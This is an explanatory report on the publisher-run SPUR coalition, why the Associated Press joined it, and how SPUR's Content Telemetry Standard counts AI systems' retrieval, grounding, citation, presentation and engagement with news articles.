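# The Associated Press, SPUR and the standard for reporting how AI systems use news

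## How AI systems use news articles, and what publishers can see of it

In July 2026 the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, joined SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights), a coalition run by news publishers. AP was the first US founding member, according to Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?*. SPUR writes the Content Telemetry Standard, a common format in which AI companies would report each use of a publisher's work. Telemetry is data a running system sends out about its activity.

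SPUR released version 1.0 of the standard on 2 October 2026. Granger (2026) covered the launch in *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard* and explained that the standard was created because news organisations have struggled to find out whether AI products use their reporting, let alone how. The reasons for this difficulty are mostly technical and relate to where in an AI system the use happens.

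### Training and retrieval

An AI company can use a news article to train a model, or it can fetch the article later to answer a question. In training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through a language model and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Each article changes those numbers slightly. When the finished model answers a question, nobody can identify when it used a particular article, so counting uses per article makes little sense.

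In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, an AI system finds an article when a question comes in and gives the text to the model along with the question. Answering questions about news depends heavily on RAG, because a model whose training ended in the spring has no information about an election in the autumn. Retrieval consists of separate acts, such as fetching a page, using it in an answer and showing a link. The company that runs the system can count these acts, and SPUR wants them reported.

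A licence can cover either use or both. Amazon's deals with the New York Times, Condé Nast and Hearst, for example, cover both training and features in products such as the Alexa assistant, according to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026).

### The path of one question

Suppose someone asks an AI search product whether the central bank changed interest rates this week. Software around the model turns the question into one or more search queries. It runs them against the live web or an index, a collection of pages that the company or a supplier has already gathered, and gets back a list of candidate articles.

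Next the system needs the text of those articles. It can request each page from the publisher's site or use a copy it stored earlier. Either way, it usually gets more than it needs. OpenAttribution, a not-for-profit standards body that runs a free service for collecting usage reports, gives the example of a system that fetches 30 articles and loads only 3 into its context, the material from which the model writes its answer. This loading step is called grounding. The numbers are illustrative and products will differ, but the gap between the articles fetched and the articles used is important.

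The model then writes the answer. It may quote an article, paraphrase it, link to it, or draw on it without mentioning it. OpenAttribution points out that one article can shape every answer in a long session without ever being credited. The product then shows the answer to the user, perhaps with an excerpt or source links that the user may click.

### What the server log records

A publisher's main evidence of all this is its server log, the list that a web server keeps of every request for a page. An entry typically holds the time, the page's address, the network address of the requester and the name that the requesting program gives for itself. For the question about interest rates, the log would hold this:

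| Step | Entry in the publisher's log |
|---|---|
| The user asks and the system searches an index | None |
| The system fetches the article from the site | One request, with the program's name |
| The system takes a stored copy instead | None |
| The system picks the articles it will work from | None |
| The model writes the answer, with or without a link | None |
| The product shows the answer to the user | None |
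| The user clicks through to the article | One visit, often with the site the reader came from |

So there are at most two entries, and there are none when the system works from a stored copy and the user doesn't click. OpenAttribution notes in its documentation that retrieval is the only stage a publisher can observe without the AI system's cooperation. The publisher can observe it only when the request reaches the publisher's site.

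Publishers' counts of how often AI systems use their articles are least accurate when the systems serve stored copies. The media journalist Ulrike Langer, who wrote about the standard in her newsletter in July 2026, describes an extreme case in which an AI system fetches an article once and then serves it a thousand times from that copy. The publisher has only a single log entry from months earlier.

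The log can also overstate how much an article is used. Suppose the same system fetches a second article thirty separate times and discards it each time because other sources answer the question better. The log now contains thirty requests for an article that contributed to no answers and one request for an article that contributed to a thousand. A publisher that ranked its articles by AI requests would get the order backwards. A bigger or better log would not solve the problem, because an article can be used more or fewer times than it is fetched.

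The names in the log are another weak point. Crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically, are supposed to give their names with each request. A publisher can list in a text file on its site, robots.txt, which crawlers may fetch which pages, but a crawler that ignores the file still gets the page unless the publisher also blocks it by technical means. The publisher also has to know which names to list. The IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, added a chapter of suggested crawler names to version 2.0 of its guidance on opting out of AI use, and it notes that no formal industry standard for such opt-outs exists yet.

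Many publishers use the file anyway. By late 2023, 48% of major news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to Reuters Institute research cited in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). But a publisher that blocks the crawlers used for retrieval is also less likely to appear or be linked in AI answers.

It may not keep the text out of AI systems either, because AI companies can get the text from scraping services, which collect pages in bulk for their customers. Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, told Digiday that companies can get publisher content quickly with free credits from services such as Exa or Parallel, while negotiating permission takes much longer (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*). When a scraping service fetches a page, the publisher's log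 records the visit, perhaps under the name of an ordinary web browser, but doesn't show which AI product received the article. Digiday reports that some SPUR members now try to scrape their own sites to learn which protections work.

A delivery network, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, keeps copies of a publisher's pages on servers around the world and answers many requests itself, so the publisher's own server may have no record of them. But the network works for the publisher and keeps its own records. OpenAttribution offers free software that identifies AI crawlers at the delivery network and reports which crawler requested which page. Publishers have no equivalent way to see when an AI company uses a copy stored on its own machines.

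Some newsrooms try to measure how AI products use their work by asking the products questions and examining the answers. The news site Axios tests questions that its readers are likely to ask and tracks how often its journalism appears. But the same question can produce different answers and citations each time, and the method misses articles that informed an answer without being linked. Shelby Blackley, who directs search strategy at the sports site The Athletic, said of the general state of knowledge: "We have such little data across the industry that it's actually annoying." Abu-Fadel took both examples from a Reuters Institute report on how newsrooms are adapting to AI search.

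### Lost search traffic

For about two decades, publishers could manage without knowing much about how search engines used their pages. Google copied the pages into its index and sent readers back. Each visit brought in income, through advertising or subscriptions, and gave the publisher a record that someone had found the article useful. If an AI answer satisfies the reader without a visit, the publisher loses both the income and the record.

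Estimates of the loss vary with the source and the months compared. Reuters reported in October that Google search referrals had fallen 33% worldwide (*NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use*, The Straits Times, 2026). The figure comes from the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, which got it from Chartbeat, a company whose software counts visits for publishers. It compares November 2025 with November 2024 across 2,576 sites and covers only unpaid search results. Referrals to the 797 American sites in the group fell 38%.

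The 33% figure was already eleven months old when Reuters used it, and Chartbeat has a newer one. Abu-Fadel reports that Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep a fall as in the year before. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, gives the same number. Multiplying the 33% and the 40% together would count the overlap from July to November 2025 twice.

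Chartbeat's quarterly figures suggest that the overlap matters quite a lot. Search engines supplied about 21% of pageviews at North American publishers until the third quarter of 2025. That share fell to 16% and then 13% in the next two quarters, and was 12% in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*).

Individual companies can do much worse than the average. Reach, Britain's largest commercial news publisher, reported in July 2026 that its Google referrals had fallen 55% in a year. It halved its interim dividend and told investors it no longer expected a recovery. PPC Land's *Publishers threaten to cut Google off as ad supply falls* (2026) notes that Google's parent company reported a 17% rise in search advertising revenue on the same day. Small sites have lost a larger share of their search traffic than large ones.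 Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* (2026) puts the loss at 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 pageviews a day and 22% for sites with more than 100,000.

It is much less clear whether publishers are losing readers overall. Average weekly pageviews across Chartbeat's network fell only 6%, from 7.64 billion in 2024, an exceptional year for elections, to 7.19 billion in 2025. Readers came more often through links within a publisher's own site, and through emails, apps and private messages.

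A chart by the analytics firm Similarweb in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows a much larger fall, with US visits to top news sites down 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. But the comparison starts in the month of a presidential election and ends in late summer, which probably inflates the starting figure. The fall in search traffic is well established, but the fall in total traffic could be anywhere from modest to severe, depending on the publisher.

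The Reuters Institute says it is unclear how much of publishers' loss of search traffic is due to AI Overviews, the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results. At the time of the institute's report, Google mostly left the summaries off searches about hard news, and publishers with weather pages, TV guides and horoscopes were more likely to lose traffic.

Links in AI products seem to send publishers few readers. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, studied more than 68,000 Google searches by 900 Americans and found that people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview 1% of the time, as Abu-Fadel recounts. Referrals from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of pageviews in Chartbeat's network.

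### Licences priced without usage data

If visits no longer pay for the journalism, a publisher can try to charge AI companies for using its articles. In a Reuters Institute survey of 280 digital leaders in the news business, 20% expected substantial income from AI licensing, 49% expected a minor contribution, and another 20% expected none.

Without a count of how often its articles are used, a publisher negotiating a licence cannot tell how much it is being offered per use. In a hypothetical case, an AI company offers a publisher $5 million a year. If the company's products draw on the publisher's articles 50 million times that year, the fee comes to 10 cents a use. If they do so 5 billion times, it comes to a tenth of a cent. The AI company can work out the rate from its own systems.

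Publishers signed the early deals without data on how AI systems used their articles. David Buttle, a key architect of SPUR's standard, told Langer that such agreements were not built around usage data. He has an obvious interest in making that point, but he was also heavily involved in the *Financial Times*' agreement with OpenAI. Langer writes that publishers signed every existing deal without this data, which is hard for outsiders to check because the companies keep the terms largely private.

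Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have started to introduce their own reports on how they use content, Springer told Digiday, according to Abu-Fadel. Each company decides what to count, so a publisher that receives all three reports may well be unable to add their figures together.

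## What SPUR is and why the Associated Press joined

SPUR wants AI companies to report their use of news in one format, and wants news organisations to decide what that format contains. Digiday accurately calls the coalition "publisher-run", since news organisations founded it, fund it and hold the seats on its board.

### Who runs SPUR and who pays for it

Five British news organisations started the coalition: the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph. The Belgian publisher Mediahuis, the French press group CMA Media and AP joined later, but SPUR also calls them founding members because the term refers to a class of membership. Founding members pay higher fees than other members and sit on the board, as Tobitt explained in *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* (2026).

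Most of the other publishers are standard members. Associate members pay only a nominal fee, either because they are small or because they want to show support without a full commitment. Affiliate members are organisations that represent publishers, such as WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers.

Membership of the SPUR Coalition is open to organisations whose primary activity is original journalism, and trade bodies can apply to be affiliates. SPUR seems to apply the journalism requirement fairly loosely. Its October recruits included RUSI, a British defence think tank, and the consumer advice site MoneySavingExpert, according to Granger (2026) in *AI doesn't adhere to borders*. AI companies don't qualify, though SPUR invites developers to contact it, according to the SPUR Coalition's *Frequently asked questions*.

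According to the SPUR Coalition, its initial founders paid for everything until June 2026, and membership fees were due to add to the budget later. The Straits Times reported that all the money still came from members in October.

Publishers control SPUR, but they don't do all of its work. Granger calls David Buttle, who runs the consultancy DJB Strategies, a co-founder, and Tobitt names him as one of the people leading SPUR behind the scenes. The SPUR Coalition also credits unnamed "technical partners" with helping its members develop the standard.

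SPUR describes itself as a non-profit, but in August 2026 it was not yet a legal entity. SPUR told members that month that it was close to finishing the legal framework for an industry-owned non-profit and planned to set it up formally in the following months, according to a summary by the Independent Media Association, an affiliate member.

### Why SPUR does not sell licences

SPUR's members make their own deals with AI companies. SPUR says it is not a collective licensing body, which would negotiate on behalf of many rights holders at once and share out the income. Several founders already had deals when they started SPUR. According to Tobitt (2026), in *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping*, the Guardian and the Financial Times had agreements with both OpenAI and Google, while the BBC and the Telegraph had none.

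Douglas McCabe, the Guardian's chief strategy officer, presented this as a strength at a publishers' congress in June, saying the founders could get deals on their own and had created SPUR anyway. He also argued that collective licensing would "minimise the outcome" for publishers. The chief executive of Le Monde, which also has deals, expressed doubts at the same congress about whether SPUR was worth joining.

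SPUR will not set prices either, but it wants to reach a view on how AI companies should pay, for example each time they fetch a page or each time they produce an answer. If an AI system fetches an article once and uses it in a thousand answers, the publisher would be paid once if it charges per fetch and a thousand times if it charges per answer. SPUR's view could therefore have a large effect on what its members earn.

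Other groups have written standards for AI and publishing that differ from SPUR's in purpose and in who runs them. The IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body, has a set of protocols called CoMP. Digiday describes CoMP as mainly covering what happens before a crawler takes a page, while SPUR covers what happens afterwards. Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, lets publishers set terms for AI use, and the non-profit behind it does license collectively. About 1,500 media organisations, including AP, have endorsed RSL, so AP evidently doesn't see it as a rival to SPUR.

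When SPUR launched, Microsoft was piloting a marketplace for content and Amazon was planning something similar. SPUR hopes to influence how such marketplaces charge. Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, an executive at the New York Times, said on joining in October that she wanted standards that were "not unilaterally set by tech platforms".

A weakness of publisher control is that SPUR's members can define a good usage report, but the AI companies hold the data and would have to agree to send it.

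### From five members to more than eighty

In June 2025 Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times, told a media conference in Britain that the industry could use a "kind of NATO for news". He complained that publishers were each spending more every year just to keep AI companies away from their work, and thought they should collaborate more.

Slade and the heads of the other four founders published an open letter the following February. They wrote that AI developers had scraped and reused journalism without common standards for permission or payment. They invited media leaders around the world to join them "as founding members", which explains how a company could become a founding member months later. InPublishing's *The Guardian joins coalition* has the letter's full text.

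| Date in 2026 | Who joined | Total members |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | BBC, Financial Times, Guardian, Sky News, Telegraph | 5 |
| 11 May | Mediahuis | 6 |
| 3 June | CMA Media and about 30 others | 36 or 37 |
| July | Associated Press | 37 or 38 |
| August | Various, over the summer | Almost 60 |
| 12 October | New York Times, Agence France-Presse, The Economist and about 40 others | More than 80 |

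Accounts of this history disagree in several places, including the date of SPUR's launch. Digiday and the SPUR Coalition's *Mediahuis joins as founding member* say March, but the launch was in February. Tobitt and The Irish Times' *UK media groups unite to tackle AI ‘scraping’ of journalism* (2026) both covered the open letter on 26 February, and SPUR's own announcement in June puts the launch at the end of February.

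Digiday also lists The Times of London as a founder, while other accounts list the Telegraph. Journalism UK's *BBC, FT, Guardian, Sky and The Times unite in SPUR coalition* names The Times in its headline but Telegraph Media Group in the article. The open letter shows that the Telegraph, not The Times, was a founder. Anna Jones, the Telegraph's chief executive, signed it, and nobody from The Times did.

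Sources differ on whether CMA Media is a founding member. Arab News' *Western media join forces to confront AI challenges* lists it as a new member rather than a founder, and SPUR left it off the list of founders when it announced AP's arrival. But SPUR had introduced CMA Media in June as a "new founding member", and the company's deputy chief executive said it was joining "at board level". Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, also counts it as a founder. Including CMA Media, SPUR has eight founding members.

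SPUR announced the June intake at WAN-IFRA's congress in Marseille. It said 30 members had joined but named 31, which is probably why its total appears as 36 in one place and 37 in another. Eighteen of the 31 were publishers or broadcasters, including seven from Canada, and the other 13 were organizations that represent publishers.

The October total is harder to establish. The best figure is Reuters' count of more than 80 members in over 20 countries. Adding 40 new members to the 36 from Marseille gives only 76, but that leaves out AP, and SPUR had announced more than 40. Reuters' count is hard to reconcile with the August figure, because almost 60 plus more than 40 is about 100. Some of the members SPUR announced in October had probably already signed up by August.

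The number of members is also a poor measure of how many newsrooms SPUR represents, because one member that joined in October, the Independent Community News Network, represents 120 small publishers. Press Gazette, the trade publication Tobitt writes for, joined the same month, so some of the most detailed reporting on SPUR now comes from an associate member.

### What the Associated Press sells

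Newspapers, broadcasters and websites pay AP to use its news text, pictures and video in their own products. New York newspapers set it up in the mid-nineteenth century to share the cost of reporting distant news, and it remains an independent not-for-profit.

Licensing content brought in 82% of AP's revenue in 2023, according to Tobitt's *Advertising, philanthropy and AI*. Another 5% came from software for newsrooms, 4% from providing facilities and journalists to broadcasters, and 9% from other sources. A typical newspaper publisher can also earn money from its own readers through subscriptions and advertising. AP's public site, apnews.com, carries advertising and takes donations, but AP's chief revenue officer, Kristin Heitmann, didn't expect digital advertising ever to exceed about 10% of revenue.

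American newspapers once supplied all of AP's income and now supply about a tenth. AP's newspaper revenue fell 25% in four years, according to *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation* (Bauder and Lichtenberg, 2026). Two of the largest American newspaper groups, Gannett and McClatchy, dropped AP's news service in 2024, and in the spring of 2026 a third, Lee Enterprises, was trying to leave its contract early. About 40% of AP's revenue comes from outside the United States, according to an account by the public relations firm Edelman, written after a lunch with AP's chief executive.

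AP's revenue from technology companies tripled over the same four years. AP gave no dollar figure, so the growth could have started from a small base, and the category includes more than AI licensing. Still, Heitmann said that if you think of any large technology company, "they are a customer of ours".

This business model makes it especially hard for AP to see when AI systems use its work. Thousands of media outlets use that work too, and an AI system can often take an AP story from a customer's site. The request then appears in the customer's server log, not AP's. A newspaper can at least count the crawlers that visit its own pages, but visits to AP's own pages may be a small part of all crawler visits to AP stories.

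### AP's agreements with AI companies

AP was one of the first news organisations to license its work to an AI developer. In July 2023 it let OpenAI use part of its text archive in return for access to OpenAI's technology and expertise. O'Brien (2023) reported in *ChatGPT creator OpenAI signs deal with AP to license news stories* that the two did not disclose the financial terms. Heitmann later said the archive went back to 1985 and that AP had wanted to establish the principle that developers need a licence for training.

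The licence was non-exclusive and ran for two years, according to *OpenAI Licenses News Archives*, and it covered only training. Unlike OpenAI's agreements with other publishers around that time, it gave OpenAI no specific right to summarise AP's stories or link to them. A two-year licence from July 2023 would have ended in July 2025, but OpenAI was still among AP's licensees in April 2026, according to Axios' *AP plans staff cuts, restructuring amid broader business shift* (2026). The two companies have presumably renewed the deal or made a new one.

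The next agreements were with the information companies LexisNexis, in July 2024, and Dow Jones, in November 2024, according to the consultancy J.S. Held.

PBS's *Google signs deal with AP to deliver up-to-date news* (2025) reports that in January 2025 Google agreed to take a feed of real-time AP news to help its Gemini chatbot answer questions. It was Google's first such deal with a news publisher. Because AP sends the text to Google directly, AP could not use its server log to count how often Gemini uses a story. That year AP also began selling data to businesses that build their own AI systems, through an online marketplace run by Snowflake, a data company.

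AP then became a launch partner in Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, along with People Inc. and USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett). According to Columbia Journalism Review, Microsoft planned to pay publishers when AI products used their content, and its own assistant, Copilot, would be the first buyer. Digiday's *Associated Press deal cements Microsoft’s quiet rise in AI licensing* describes the arrangement as pay-per-use. Axios lists Amazon as a licensee too.

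In a little over two years, AP went from licensing an archive for training to joining a marketplace that pays by use. Under a pay-per-use contract, the payment depends on how often the content is used, and for Copilot the party that can see that count is Microsoft, the buyer.

### Why AP joined

AP publicly explained its decision to join in quite general terms. Daisy Veerasingham, its president and chief executive, said that reliable information depended on a shared commitment from news organisations, brands and technology platforms. She wanted intellectual property to be "properly valued and protected". She said AP was joining because it believed collaboration among these groups was "crucial not only to innovation but to the future of trusted information" (InPublishing, *The Associated Press joins the SPUR Coalition as founding member*).

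Veerasingham didn't mention scraping, usage counts or any AI company. SPUR was blunter in the same announcement, saying AP would help it tackle the unlicensed use of journalism and the lack of transparency about how AI systems use it. The difference in tone is understandable, because many of the companies SPUR wants to hear from are AP customers whose spending has grown.

Others have been more specific, but about what SPUR gains from AP rather than why AP joined. Gert Ysebaert, chief executive of Mediahuis, said AP's experience as a licensor would strengthen the coalition's work. In Digiday's view, AP brings knowledge of how to value, license and enforce rights in news, and its membership shows that SPUR is serious about commercial standards.

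AP probably joined partly because of how it makes money, though it has not said so. It earns most of its income from licensing, technology companies are a growing source of that income, and at least one of its AI agreements pays by use. A common usage report would therefore be worth more to AP than to a publisher that sells mostly subscriptions.

AP's arrival also helped fill a gap in SPUR's membership. Most of the AI companies that SPUR wants to influence are American, but the coalition had no American members at launch. Columbia Journalism Review's *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026), a commentary by a non-executive director of the Guardian's parent company, asked whether SPUR should accept the Washington Post, given that its owner, Jeff Bezos, has much of his wealth tied up in the AI economy. AP's ownership doesn't raise this problem, and Heitmann has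 joked about wishing that AP had a billionaire benefactor. AP does depend on technology companies for some of its revenue, but so do the Guardian and the Financial Times.

### What a founding member can decide

AP's board seat gives it a say in what the coalition describes as SPUR's technical, strategic and "engagement" priorities. The timing probably made the seat more valuable. SPUR had published a draft of its standard on 12 June and was taking comments until 24 July, so AP joined after a working group had written the draft but before the coalition settled version 1.0. The legal framework was also unfinished, which gave the founders a chance to shape the rules SPUR will operate under.

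AP is one of SPUR's eight founders, and a founder's power is limited. Members keep full control of their own commercial relationships, so the board can't tell the Guardian what to charge OpenAI or require AP to put usage reporting into its next contract with Google. Joining also did not commit any of AP's customers to send it usage reports.

### Who joined after AP

Ysebaert called AP's decision an "important milestone", and the later membership gives that some support. The European Alliance of News Agencies, which has 33 member agencies, became an affiliate after AP joined. Agence France-Presse, another of the world's big news agencies, joined in October, as did the New York Times and The Atlantic. These are the sort of members one would expect if AP's decision had reassured other agencies and American publishers.

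SPUR was already growing quickly when AP joined. Its largest proportional jump, from 6 members to 36, came in Marseille a month earlier. The new members included two American trade bodies, Digital Content Next and the News/Media Alliance, so AP was not the first American organisation to join, though it was the first to join as a founder. By August SPUR had held more than 150 meetings with prospective members around the world, and some of the later recruits may have been close to joining anyway.

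There were other reasons to join by October. Version 1.0 of the standard had come out ten days before the announcement, and search traffic was still falling. The New York Times had been suing OpenAI since December 2023, so it hardly needed AP to persuade it that unlicensed use was a problem. Grossman-Cohen cited protecting copyrighted content and keeping technology platforms from setting the standards alone, and she did not mention AP. AP also seems unlikely to have influenced Blog Preston, a local news site in the north of England that joined at the same time.

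AP may well have made SPUR more attractive to some of these organisations, but the order in which they joined isn't enough to establish this. The make-up of the board certainly changed. In October AP was still the only American organisation among the eight founding members.

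## The five kinds of use the standard counts

Version 1.0 of the Content Telemetry Standard has five usage events. An AI company would report when its system retrieves a piece of content, grounds an answer in it, cites it or presents it to the user, and when the user engages with it. SPUR's June draft had the same five events, though it used "displayed" instead of "presented". OpenAttribution's specification also has these five stages. Version 1.0 may differ from both in some details.

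### What triggers each event

A system retrieves an article when it fetches the text. Langer, who described the draft in July, writes that this counts even if the text comes from a cached copy, so retrievals include fetches that never reach the publisher's server. OpenAttribution's documentation also counts fetches through a content marketplace. An article that only appears in search results presumably doesn't count until the system takes its text. The publisher learns from a retrieval only that the article was a candidate for an answer.

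Retrievals are also easy to count twice. OpenAttribution's *Glossary* allows several parties, such as the AI company and the publisher's delivery network, to report the same retrieval, and the publisher has to match up their reports before calculating a total.

Abu-Fadel explains that in version 1.0, a grounded event records that content has entered the model's context. *Controlling the Machines* (Sweeting, 2026) quotes SPUR's announcement, which defines the term slightly differently, as content "used as the underlying evidence or reference for an AI answer". A system can load an article into the context and the model can then write its answer without using it. Loading is much easier to count than use, because it is an ordinary software step that a program can log. No log shows how much each article in the context contributed to the answer.

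The safest reading of a grounded event is therefore that the model had the article available when it wrote. OpenAttribution's *Know when AI uses your content* describes grounding as capturing "what actually influenced the response", which seems too strong. Grounding is still probably the most valuable of the five events for a publisher, because it separates the articles a system loaded from the ones it discarded. OpenAttribution made it a separate stage in its specification only in May 2026, a month before SPUR published its draft.

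An AI product cites an article when it explicitly credits it or links to it, according to Digiday. Naming the newspaper seems to be enough, even without a link, but using the article's facts without credit or a link is not.

In OpenAttribution's specification, presenting means that the product shows the user the content in a card, a sidebar or something similar. *SPUR publishes 'common language' for tracking AI use of publisher content* (Tobitt, 2026) describes the draft's version as a user actually seeing the content, either through a reference or embedded in the answer. The publisher learns whether people had a chance to notice its work. A citation alone doesn't establish this, because many products keep their sources behind a button.

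Engagement is the broadest category. Tobitt's list for the draft has clicking, copying, sharing and directing an AI agent to act, and Digiday's includes expanding an answer or spending time reading it. Only the click brings a reader to the publisher's site, so a publisher that treats engaged events as visits will overestimate its traffic. It is also unclear what the user has to engage with, because OpenAttribution limits the event to content that the answer cited, while Digiday describes it as interaction with the response. Under Digiday's description, someone who spends two minutes reading an answer based on three articles might generate an engaged event for each of them.

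Publishers could use these figures for more than licensing. When the draft came out, Jon Slade of the Financial Times said that seeing where their work is valuable inside AI products would help publishers decide where to put their resources. A newspaper might find, for instance, that AI products ground far more answers in its court reports than in its columns.

### One answer from thirty articles

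The following example extends OpenAttribution's 30-article example to all five events, again with invented numbers. Suppose each article comes from a different publisher. An assistant fetches all 30, grounds its answer in 3 and cites 2 of those. It shows the user a link to publisher A's article but puts publisher B's in a list of sources that stays collapsed. The user reads the answer and leaves without clicking, copying or sharing anything.

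| Publisher | Retrieved | Grounded | Cited | Presented | Engaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All 30 together | 30 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 36 |

Thirty of the 36 events are retrievals, and most of those led to no further use. The 27 publishers learn little that they couldn't have found in their server logs, at least if the assistant fetched the articles from their own sites.

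Publisher C gains the most from the standard. Its log would contain a single request, just like the logs of the 27, and its name would not appear in the answer. Only the grounded event shows that the assistant did more with C's article than fetch it.

OpenAttribution suggests comparing groundings with citations to see how much of a publisher's influence goes uncredited. In this example the ratio is 3 to 2, so one grounded article in three gets no credit. The ratio means very little for a single answer but could be useful over a month. If AI products ground 9,000 answers in C's articles and cite them in 3,000, C gets no credit for two thirds of the groundings. C could compare that figure between AI companies, or before and after a company redesigns its product.

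The ratio also depends on how many articles a system loads, so a lower ratio doesn't always mean better crediting. For example, an assistant that loads ten articles, uses two and cites both has a ratio of 5 to 1. Another that loads three, uses them all and cites two has a ratio of 1.5 to 1, even though it used one article without credit. An AI company could also improve its ratio by loading fewer articles. A high ratio gives a publisher good reason to ask questions, but it isn't by itself evidence that a product is hiding its sources.

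### Hard cases

Suppose an AI company fetches an article on Monday and answers questions from its stored copy until Friday. OpenAttribution's specification requires a grounded event in every session that the copy influences. The number of retrieved events is less certain. Langer's account implies one retrieved event each time the system reads the stored copy. Tobitt describes the draft's retrieval stage as retrieval "from a website", which could mean only one retrieved event for the whole week. If two AI companies interpret retrieval differently, a publisher won't be able to compare their retrieval figures, but it could still compare their grounding figures.

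Long conversations create a similar problem. In OpenAttribution's sample report, a grounded event applies to the whole session, so an article that stays in the context while the user asks ten questions would apparently count once, even if it shaped all ten answers. A publisher relying on this count would underestimate how many answers used its work, and the error would be largest for the articles people asked about most.

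Paraphrases are hard to classify because accounts differ on what counts as a citation. OpenAttribution's sample citation is a paraphrase, so a product can cite an article without quoting it. Tobitt and Digiday both describe a citation in SPUR's draft as explicit. An answer that rewords an article and names the newspaper cites it on either view, but if the answer names nobody, SPUR's draft would probably count the use only as a grounding.

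A newspaper whose exclusive story is rewritten without credit receives a retrieved event and a grounded event. So does a newspaper whose article the system loaded but the model did not use. They would have to read the answer itself to tell the two cases apart, which is rather unsatisfactory for news publishers.

An answer can also cite a page that the system never loaded. The model may produce a link it picked up in training, or the product may attach a search result to a sentence after the model has written it. Under the definitions, this is a cited event with no grounded event before it, because the answer refers to the article. One of OpenAttribution's code samples reports a retrieval and then a citation with no grounding in between, although the sample may be older than the grounding stage. A publisher should want to know about such cases, because the product may be attributing claims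 to an article that doesn't contain them. They would also make the ratio of groundings to citations look better than it should.

It is unclear whether an excerpt counts as "presented" if it is at the bottom of a long answer and the user never scrolls down to it. Tobitt's account of the draft suggests that the user has to see the excerpt, while OpenAttribution's glossary suggests that the product only has to put it on the page. SPUR's change of name from "displayed" to "presented" doesn't resolve this. Online advertising had the same problem and ended up with separate counts for the ads that a page delivered and the ads that a reader could have seen. An AI company can easily log what it sent to the screen, but it needs extra measurement in the app to know what was visible.

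Sometimes AI systems use news without a reader present. A company might run an agent overnight that reads the news and updates a spreadsheet of supply risks. The agent retrieves articles, grounds its work in them and may cite them in the spreadsheet, but it has nobody to present them to and nobody clicks. The draft counts a user directing an agent to act as engagement, but this agent is working without instructions from a reader. Grounding is the most useful measure of this kind of use, because almost none of it appears in the categories that resemble traditional readership.

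Abu-Fadel reports that support for images, video and audio was one of the main changes between the draft and version 1.0. This matters a lot to AP, which sells pictures and video as well as text. The five events apply reasonably well to these formats, but there are new ways for one event to occur without another. A product might place a news photograph beside an answer without giving the picture to the model, which would be a presented event with no grounding. A model might work from the transcript of a video, in which case the publisher would want to know whether the report concerns the video or the text. A voice assistant that plays part of a radio bulletin presents it without displaying anything, which may be why SPUR changed the word to "presented".

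### Training

The five events all concern what happens when an AI system answers a question or carries out a task. Judging by this list, the standard does not count training, since none of the events involves adding an article to a training set or adjusting a model with it. SPUR's announcement lists the same five uses, although its statement that "AI agents and model builders" would record how they use media content could suggest a wider scope.

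A crawler that collects training data can still appear in the figures, because OpenAttribution's crawler-detection software reports a retrieval whatever the crawler's purpose. The publisher then sees a retrieved event with no grounding, just as it would if a search product had retrieved the article and discarded it, even though the text may have permanently become part of a model's training data.

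Carpenter, Mellins-Cohen and Westin, who write about scholarly publishing, say that use in training and use at answer time would have to be measured separately. The workshop they describe, of nearly three dozen experts, chose to focus on answer time. The distinction affects news publishers' contracts. AP's first licence to OpenAI covered only training, so even perfect reporting under SPUR's standard would have given AP no grounded events from it.

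### How COUNTER counts AI use of research

COUNTER Metrics sets the rules for counting how often people use scholarly journals and books online, and libraries look at those counts when they decide what to buy. In April 2026, COUNTER Metrics published optional rules for AI systems.

COUNTER focused on "meaningful use", which Carpenter and colleagues define as content incorporated into the final AI-generated answer. This excludes content that a system only retrieved or considered. COUNTER Metrics' *Best Practice Generative and Agentic AI usage metrics* (2026) applies this definition to chunks, the passages, usually 100 to 300 words long, into which AI systems divide longer texts. It counts only the chunks that the system selects for "final synthesis" and leaves out chunks that the system assessed earlier, "to avoid counting system noise".

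If an AI system uses seven chunks of one journal article in an answer, COUNTER records seven "total investigations" and one "unique investigation". If the system had access to the full text, COUNTER also records seven "total requests" and one "unique request". The totals show roughly how much of the article the system used, and the unique counts prevent a long article from counting as several.

In the invented example, with one chunk from each article, publishers A, B and C would each get one investigation under the April rules, and the other 27 would get none. A's link makes no difference, because COUNTER's count does not depend on whether the answer credited the article. The count therefore resembles SPUR's grounded event more than its cited event.

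But the two may not be identical, depending on what "final" means. If selecting a chunk for synthesis just means loading it for the model's last step, COUNTER and SPUR count nearly the same thing. If the chunk has to be incorporated into the answer, as Carpenter and colleagues put it, then C's article would not be counted when the model loaded it but didn't use it. This stricter test is closer to what most people would call use, but it is harder to apply because someone would have to judge which passages were incorporated into the answer.

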